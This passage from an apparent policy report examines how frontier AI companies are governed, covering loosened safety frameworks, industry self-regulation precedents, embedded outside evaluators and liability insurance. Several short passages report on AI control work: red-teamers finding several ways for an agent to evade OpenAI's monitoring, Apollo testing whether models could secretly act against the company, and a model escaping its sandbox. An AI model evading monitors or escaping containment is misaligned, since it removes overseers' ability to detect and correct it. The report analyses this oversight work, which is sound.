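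Perhaps more important, Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Anthropic also made clear that it would not slow down alone. The people who bought shares in November did so on that understanding, so if Anthropic later decided to slow down alone, it would have to explain the change.

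### How the companies loosened their frameworks

Anthropic's central promise in its 2023 safety framework was that it would not move on to more dangerous models until it had the safeguards to match, and that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which gives outsiders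 more to check than the old policy did.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones. It promised to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly what it was doing, and stay more careful than the rival.

Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss, because a company that promises to stop alone may just let another take the lead. But if every company measures itself against the others, nobody is responsible for the total risk. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the combined risk almost 10%. Each can truthfully say that the other nine already pose a risk of nearly 9%, and that it adds less than one percentage point.

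The revisions also show that a company controls its own framework. Anthropic voluntarily made the 2023 promise and voluntarily withdrew it, at about the time it started to look burdensome. A promise that a company can rewrite is useful as a statement of intent and gives employees and journalists a basis for complaints, but it can't hold the company to a decision that its leaders no longer want to make.

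### Whether a careful company should close

Some people think a company that takes these dangers seriously should not be building frontier models. They want one such company to shut down and say publicly that it is doing so because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. They argue that governments would find it very hard to ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars in value. The closure would also weaken each company's excuse for carrying on, which is that the others will never stop.

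A less drastic version would have the company stop building more powerful models and spend all its money on safety research and on getting the industry to cooperate. The money could last a long time. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, about 70 times what 13 major safety funders together expected to give in 2026. But it has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, and its suppliers would still expect payment.

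The usual reply is that the company would lose all its influence. Its customers would move to OpenAI and Google, and their money would pay for those companies' next models. Many of its engineers would probably follow, taking what they knew with them. The company could no longer set an example for rivals or study the most capable models from the inside. Governments might pay attention only briefly, and some people would assume that the company was failing and using a noble cause as an excuse.

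Supporters of closing answer that researchers can do much of their work on existing models or negotiate access to another company's. They are right about existing models, but a company that had just called its rivals reckless might struggle to get access to theirs.

The models of racing don't settle whether a careful company should leave the race. In Gan's model, having one company fewer usually lowers the risk, which favors leaving. But the companies in that model are equally careful, and the objection to leaving is that the company that left would be the most careful one. The answer depends mainly on how much that company's presence now makes the others behave better, and on whether its departure would lead to a law or an agreement. Nobody can measure the first, and the company could gamble on the second only once.

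Stopping would probably be lawful for Anthropic, since its founders and trust control the votes and its directors are allowed to put the public first. A company could also carry on for now, publish the evidence that would make it stop, and let someone other than its chief executive judge when that point has come. Anthropic's 2023 framework was a step in this direction, but the company dropped the framework's central promise before anyone outside could enforce it.

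### Which powers would hold

A power to stop a release works best when the release can't go ahead without a signature. Microsoft's final security review worked this way, so a product waited if the reviewers were unsure. OpenAI's safety committee is weaker because a release goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem, agrees on it and acts in time. Anthropic's rule that the board and trust must approve some risk reports is closer to Microsoft's review, but management writes the reports and so has a say in whether the rule applies.

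A board's power to fire the chief executive is less useful than it looks. Boeing's directors removed theirs without a revolt in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash, when the company was losing billions. OpenAI's directors tried to remove theirs when business was going well, and failed. A board can apparently use this power once carelessness has become expensive, but a dangerous AI model may look like a success until it does harm.

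Public benefit corporation status is weaker still, because it permits caution without requiring it. It would matter most if the leaders already wanted to hold a model back and needed protection from shareholders. The White House accord's call for independent board oversight has a similar limit, because an independent board can still approve everything the company proposes.

For now, the strongest check on OpenAI and Anthropic is what their leaders want. Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits on military use shows that this check can have some effect even when the consequences for the company are severe. But what leaders want can also change quickly, as the history of Anthropic's framework shows. Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left, their special share will disappear and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes the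 board harder to take over, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust would then matter much more than it does today.

Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should work out what a 90-day delay would cost and make sure the company could afford it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have raised that by a fifth, waiting a quarter would cost about $3.4 billion in sales, less than 3% of the cash Anthropic had before the listing. Anthropic can afford the delay, but it is more worried that its rivals will not wait too, and changing its own charter cannot make them.

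## Industry bodies that police their own members

Companies that fear being undercut by careless rivals can agree on a common standard and set up a body to enforce it, an arrangement known as self-regulation. Industries usually try this after a frightening accident, often to prevent a stricter law. Some of these bodies have made dangerous work much safer, while others have mostly improved the industry's image.

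Suppose ten companies run similar plants. Each can spend $10 million a year on careful maintenance, which lowers the yearly chance of a disaster somewhere in the industry by one percentage point. A disaster would cost every company $300 million, because the public would blame them all. If all ten are careful, each spends $10 million a year and lowers its expected loss by $30 million. But a company that skips the maintenance while the other nine do it saves $10 million and adds only $3 million to its own expected loss, so it comes out $7 million ahead.

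To prevent this, the body has to make skipping cost more than $7 million. If its inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the penalty has to be more than $14 million. If a company can avoid the penalty by resigning, its size doesn't matter. Self-regulation therefore needs a shared fate, so that companies want the body to exist, and inspectors who can recognize poor work. It also needs consequences for laggards and an outsider, usually a regulator, who makes leaving unattractive.

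### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt every American utility that owned a reactor. President Carter's commission on the accident urged the industry to set its own safety standards and check that plants met them. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a US reactor joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at a badly run plant could close well-run ones too.

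About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some of them work at other utilities' plants, so they know from experience which shortcuts are dangerous. The team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's scores. Those near the bottom had to face peers whose businesses depended on their plants. The scores also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

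Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and in 1988 the chairman retired early and the president resigned. INPO's criticism carried much more weight once a regulator had closed the plant.

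The industry's performance improved a great deal. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and Hausman found that reactors improved when they had to sell power at market prices. INPO and the regulator also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the coolant.

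### Near misses and the airlines

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. People have since filed more than two million reports.

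Learning from near misses became more systematic in the late 1990s. After two major crashes in 1996, a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and adopted a similar target. Its members worked out what had caused past accidents, ranked possible fixes by how much risk each would remove, and agreed on who would carry out each one. One fix was an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

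The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other efforts, so CAST's own effect is hard to isolate. The ground alarm, for example, was a priority for CAST, but the FAA also made it compulsory. The regulator learned from the voluntary work which rules were worth having, and those rules then applied to airlines that might not have volunteered.

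Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records from a little over three years showing 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a mile of each other there, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation.

### The chemical industry's promise

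In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

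Members judged their own progress under the codes. The association did not publish individual companies' results, and in the program's first decade it did not expel any company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that plants must report to the US government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Members cut their pollution more slowly than chemical companies outside the program. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, a program like this attracts companies that want a reputation for being careful but don't plan to earn it.

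In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the question using data on American plants from 1988 to 2001 and a statistical method meant to account for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three per 100 plants each year.

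These findings are more compatible than they seem. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and reminds the public of Bhopal, so members had good reasons to follow the codes on accidents even if nobody checked. They had less reason to reduce pollution within legal limits, which mostly affects the neighbors and seldom makes the news. Neither study tested this explanation, so it is a guess. Both studies also depend on how well the method separates the program's effects from pre-existing differences. If the explanation is right, AI companies might voluntarily share ways to stop agents from wrecking customers' systems, but do much less about harms that people can't easily trace to the companies.

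### The Frontier Model Forum

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where they found that industry groups had been key to making people safer. The AI industry's group looks more like the chemical association in its early years, a less encouraging case.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI did not. The forum publishes advice on how to test models and write safety frameworks, and it helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities.

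That agreement is the closest the AI industry has come to the airlines' reporting system, but only companies belong to it, and the public can't tell how much they share. It did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, which involved models from four of its members. The forum does not inspect, score or punish its members.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page document asks for at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

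1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
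4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks organize their risk management in much the same way. The plan is sensible because three separate groups would have a chance to notice if the controls failed at a company that followed it. But the accord has no deadlines or penalties, and it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. An auditor who finds that the controls don't work can tell the board committee, and the matter may end there. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

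The accord also doesn't settle who counts as a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would profit from strict requirements, but her concern is reasonable because a company that can choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A regulator could then enforce the industry's own rules, as the FAA does for the airlines. No such regulator exists yet, but Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would be on it.

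The White House has a framework for examining frontier models before release, which Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes as voluntary and known only to a select group of companies. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has in practice taken control of releases and runs what amounts to a licensing system, without authority from Congress. Even if that is true, a secret standard does little for self-regulation, because companies can't publicly press a competitor to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

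### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord's third layer overlaps with a promise Anthropic had already made. In September, as part of a wider plan to slow the industry down, Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

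Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examine their internal models and the reasoning those models write down as they work. METR gave each company a private report and published a joint one. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate for weeks or months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started, and that it was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed up four groups in November. The table gives the main terms the companies and evaluators have described.

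| Evaluator | Company | What it does there | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks and publishes the results | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assesses whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
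| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some results published |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two agreed on in advance, but Anthropic decides whether a particular fact falls into one of them. The company compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government agency that can order the bank to change.

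OpenAI's terms are tighter. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored an alarm, but OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and there was no record of it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which sets out these terms, welcomes the program but finds that it falls short of what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) also finds the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

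Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By early December it was using that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The right to speak publicly matters because without it, the public might mistake an inconclusive report for one that found no problems.

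Some of these groups are less independent than others. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that the two companies had become close.

Evaluators can create a security risk, because they give anyone who wants a frontier company's secrets another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on a company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, but the company then controls what they can see.

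### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough test of this approach so far began before Anthropic formally announced it. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because recursive self-improvement could leave people much less time to make AI safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

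METR measured progress with an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

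Overall, METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. The evidence for these conclusions is hard to examine in full because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

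Safety advocates should take that reason seriously, because if Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of its research, publishing the details could help its rivals do the same. But a company could also use this reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers have only METR's word that Anthropic didn't. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

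Even so, METR found something that no outsider could have found. Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In its public risk report in August, the company described a large speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

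The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and judged it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

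Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not do this job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties that close would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

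METR's record answers the first objection better than the other two. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In May 2026 it had published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a poorly designed staff survey. An evaluator afraid of upsetting Anthropic would not have written that. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which may help with staffing. But it depends on AI companies for access, and its agreement does not allow it to make Anthropic do anything.

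An evaluator without authority can still get results if the company is willing to listen. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes how one METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This change was easier for OpenAI than holding back a product, which no embedded evaluator has yet asked a company to do.

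Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand to see METR's full report. Elected officials could then check the evidence without revealing it to rivals, and the government, rather than the company, would decide who could see it.

### How AI compares

The table compares AI with the three older industries. The entries for AI describe the situation in December 2026.

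| Condition | Nuclear plants | Airlines | Chemicals, to 2001 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong | Strong | Strong for accidents, weak for pollution | Mixed |
| Inspection | Peers visit every plant | Staff report near misses, and experts study accidents | Companies assess themselves | Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI, on the companies' terms |
| Consequences for laggards | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance | Fixes that can become compulsory | Almost none | Bad publicity |
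| Regulator behind it | Can close a plant | Can ground an airline | Enforced its own rules, not the industry's codes | None with clear legal power to stop a release |

AI companies share a fate to some extent, because a disaster at one would probably bring strict laws for all. So far, however, one company's trouble has done little harm to the others. Investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares about ten weeks after it disclosed the last of its four break-ins. Customers who lose confidence in one company's agents can also buy from a rival.

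Competition also makes it much harder to copy INPO. In 1979 an American utility usually had a monopoly in its own area, so it lost nothing by teaching a neighbor to run a reactor well. INPO keeps its reports from the public but shares the results with the heads of the other utilities. Anthropic's cuts were meant to keep METR's evidence from the heads of rival AI companies.

Airlines compete for passengers but can still share safety information, because a pilot's account of a confusing runway approach doesn't help another airline sell tickets. An AI company could likewise explain how a model got out of its sandbox without revealing how it trained the model. A reporting system run by a trusted outsider, like the one NASA runs for airlines, would be the easiest of these arrangements for the AI industry to adopt. It would have to protect engineers who report their own company's mistakes and include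 xAI and other companies outside the Frontier Model Forum.

Scores would be harder, but some of what they require already exists. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly, and METR already works inside two of them. METR could run the same tests at each company and show the chief executives how they compare, without revealing how any company got its results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. A low score would have some influence on those decisions if every rival had seen it.

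But a chief executive who disliked the score could stop coming to the meetings. A utility that left INPO would have had to explain itself to its insurer and to a regulator that could close its plant. An AI company that ended its evaluators' access or abandoned the accord would face bad publicity and perhaps some angry employees. In the example of the ten plants, those consequences would have to cost a company more than $7 million a year to keep it careful. A frontier company can gain billions of dollars by releasing a model a few months early.

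## Making companies pay for harm

A company that expects to pay for the damage its products cause has a reason to prevent it, even when its customers and rivals don't care. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can create this incentive without a regulator having to write detailed rules for the technology, and court-ordered damages can cost a careless company far more than bad publicity does. But liability works only if victims can prove their case and the company can afford to pay.

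### How a future accident becomes a present cost

Suppose a company's AI agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to strangers. If the company always has to pay, this risk costs it $10 million a year on average. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $5 million a year, so it is worth buying for $3 million.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. By a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. A company that skipped the $3 million safeguard would fail this test, but one that bought it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, and strangers would bear the remaining $5 million a year. The company would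 also have little reason to invent a better safeguard or run fewer agents.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company with its industry's best practices. An AI company that is as careful as its rivals therefore has a fairly good defense, even if they are all careless.

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly bill. An insurer might charge $13 million to cover the 2% risk and $7 million to cover the 1% risk, a difference that managers will notice. But an insured company loses less in an accident, so it may take less care, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers respond by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover careless ones.

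Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. If the company in the example has only $50 million, the accident costs it at most $50 million, or $1 million a year on average, and the $3 million safeguard is no longer worth buying. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A law that requires it to insure against the full $500 million can restore its incentive to buy the safeguard.

### A penalty in the race model

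Armstrong and colleagues' race model does not include courts. As an illustration, this report adds a penalty, L, that a company must pay if it causes a disaster. L is measured relative to the value of winning the race, so at L = 1 the penalty equals that value.

As before, the rival expects s(1 − e) if it stands aside. If it cuts corners to win, its safety is just below s − Δ. It gains 1 if its system works and loses L if it doesn't, so it expects just under (s − Δ)(1 + L) − L. The leader can raise its safety to the level where these two payoffs are equal, which is (L + Δ(1 + L)) / (L + e), or to 1 if that is lower. The table uses the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

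| Penalty the company would really pay | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% |
| A quarter of the prize (L = 0.25) | 0.67 | 33% |
| As much as the prize (L = 1) | 0.93 | 7% |

If a court orders a company to pay L = 1 but the company has only a quarter of the money, the second row applies. A penalty also helps when two companies are exactly level. Without one, neither can maintain any safety, but at L = 1 each can maintain a safety of 0.67.

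These penalties are far larger than courts usually impose. If the prize is worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's valuation at its listing, a $20 billion judgment corresponds to an L of 0.013 and would raise the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.42. Penalties of the usual size could still prevent many ordinary accidents, but in this model they barely affect a race for a prize that large.

### Steam boilers

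Boiler explosions were common in the nineteenth century. The worst in American history destroyed the steamboat Sultana in April 1865 and killed more than 1,000 people. The following year, a group in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance and inspections together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and stuck safety valves, and the company could refuse to cover a boiler until the owner repaired it. The company usually spent more on inspections than on claims.

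Laws followed slowly. Massachusetts set standards for boilers in 1907, two years after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915, with help from Hartford's staff. Many states later accepted insurers' inspections in place of their own.

Boiler explosions became much rarer, although better steel and the new codes also helped, and owners who paid for inspections may already have been more careful. The inspectors had a great advantage over anyone who examines an AI model, because they could see or measure most defects and could learn from thousands of similar boilers which ones mattered.

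### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers offered little cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy as much insurance as insurers would sell. That was $60 million at the time, which insurers provided by pooling their money. The government covered the next $500 million, and nobody had to pay for damage beyond that.

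Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge on the industry. Since 1975, operators of every large American reactor have had to contribute if an accident at any of them costs more than the private insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now about $158 million per reactor, and the insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion, so the cap still leaves the public with much of the risk.

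The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adds a surcharge for those that do badly. Trout reports that these surcharges tend to match regulators' findings. The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study, their prices implied one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official 1975 report had estimated one for every 20,000. A 1992 review of real incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

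But operators already had this insurance when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979. The shared charge had existed for four years by then, and operators founded INPO only after the accident. This timing counts against the blogger aashishreddy's suggestion that the charge encouraged operators to police one another through INPO.

### Anesthesia

In the early 1980s anesthesiologists were about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of the money paid for malpractice. Harvard's teaching hospitals, which jointly owned their insurer, examined their accidents. Many of the worst happened because nobody noticed in time that a patient was not getting enough oxygen. In 1985 the hospitals required an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist to stay in the room throughout and to monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar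 national standards in 1986.

The society had also begun to collect insurers' files on finished claims. Its reviewers studied about 1,100 of them and judged that better monitoring could have prevented almost a third of the injuries. The most useful devices were the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and can reveal a misplaced breathing tube. Some insurers gave discounts to doctors who used them. The average anesthesiologist's premium fell by more than a third, after inflation, between 1985 and the early 2000s.

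The monitoring standards' contribution is less certain. Among healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals, John Eichhorn (1989) counted 10 serious accidents in about 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but with so few accidents the drop could be due to chance. Frederick Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of claims for death and brain damage had been falling since 1975, before the new devices spread, and could not link the decline to the devices.

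Still, doctors learned from the files what was going wrong, and no single hospital had enough accidents to work that out alone. AI companies have no comparable collection, and their lawyers may prefer to keep incidents private.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout's article is the fullest attempt to work out when insurers reduce harm and when they only pay for it. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research but would benefit from a law requiring insurance. The article argues that insurers reduce harm only if something is making companies less careful than they should be and insurers have both the means and a reason to correct it.

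Everyday accidents that hurt customers fail the first step, because customers already punish companies for them. Trout sees much more potential in making companies pay for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major crimes. Companies racing each other neglect these risks, partly because their founders tend to be overconfident and partly because rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. The table shows how frontier AI compares on the second step.

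| What matters | Insurers reduce harm most when | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the insurance | A few large companies do | Only a few companies are at the frontier |
| The risk | An accident is sudden and its cause is clear | Some accidents would be, but many would be hard to trace |
| The insurer | It specializes, and ideally its customers own it | No such insurer covers catastrophes |
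| The market | One insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety research | Insurers sell small policies or exclude AI |
| The law | Liability is strict and predictable | Courts are still working out the rules |

Trout concludes that requiring insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if governments design the requirement carefully. A broad law requiring about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price and exclude the worst disasters, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

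Trout instead proposes requiring only frontier companies to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, for at least $2 billion each. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much coverage, so the companies would have a reason to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If the companies couldn't agree to do this, the government could force insurers to form a pool, though this would be more expensive.

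A mutual would need engineers who understand frontier models, and most of those engineers work for its members. A member might refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods. The mutual could avoid this problem by hiring outside evaluators such as METR.

The price of insurance alone might not change companies' behavior much. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for much smaller policies. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. A 25% discount for better safeguards would equal less than seven hours of that revenue. The insurer would have more influence through its ability to refuse cover, because a company could not legally operate without it.

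### Whether the companies could pay

Many people who favor mandatory insurance for AI argue that developers are judgment-proof, meaning that they couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Trout made that argument in earlier work but now doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. No company seems to have more than about $20 billion of liability cover, so Trout asks which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. In 2025 Anthropic and smaller start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear.

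By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could pay as well. Each had about $130 billion on hand, though both had large spending commitments. Neither could pay full damages for a disaster that cost $1 trillion, and many smaller developers could not pay for one that cost far less.

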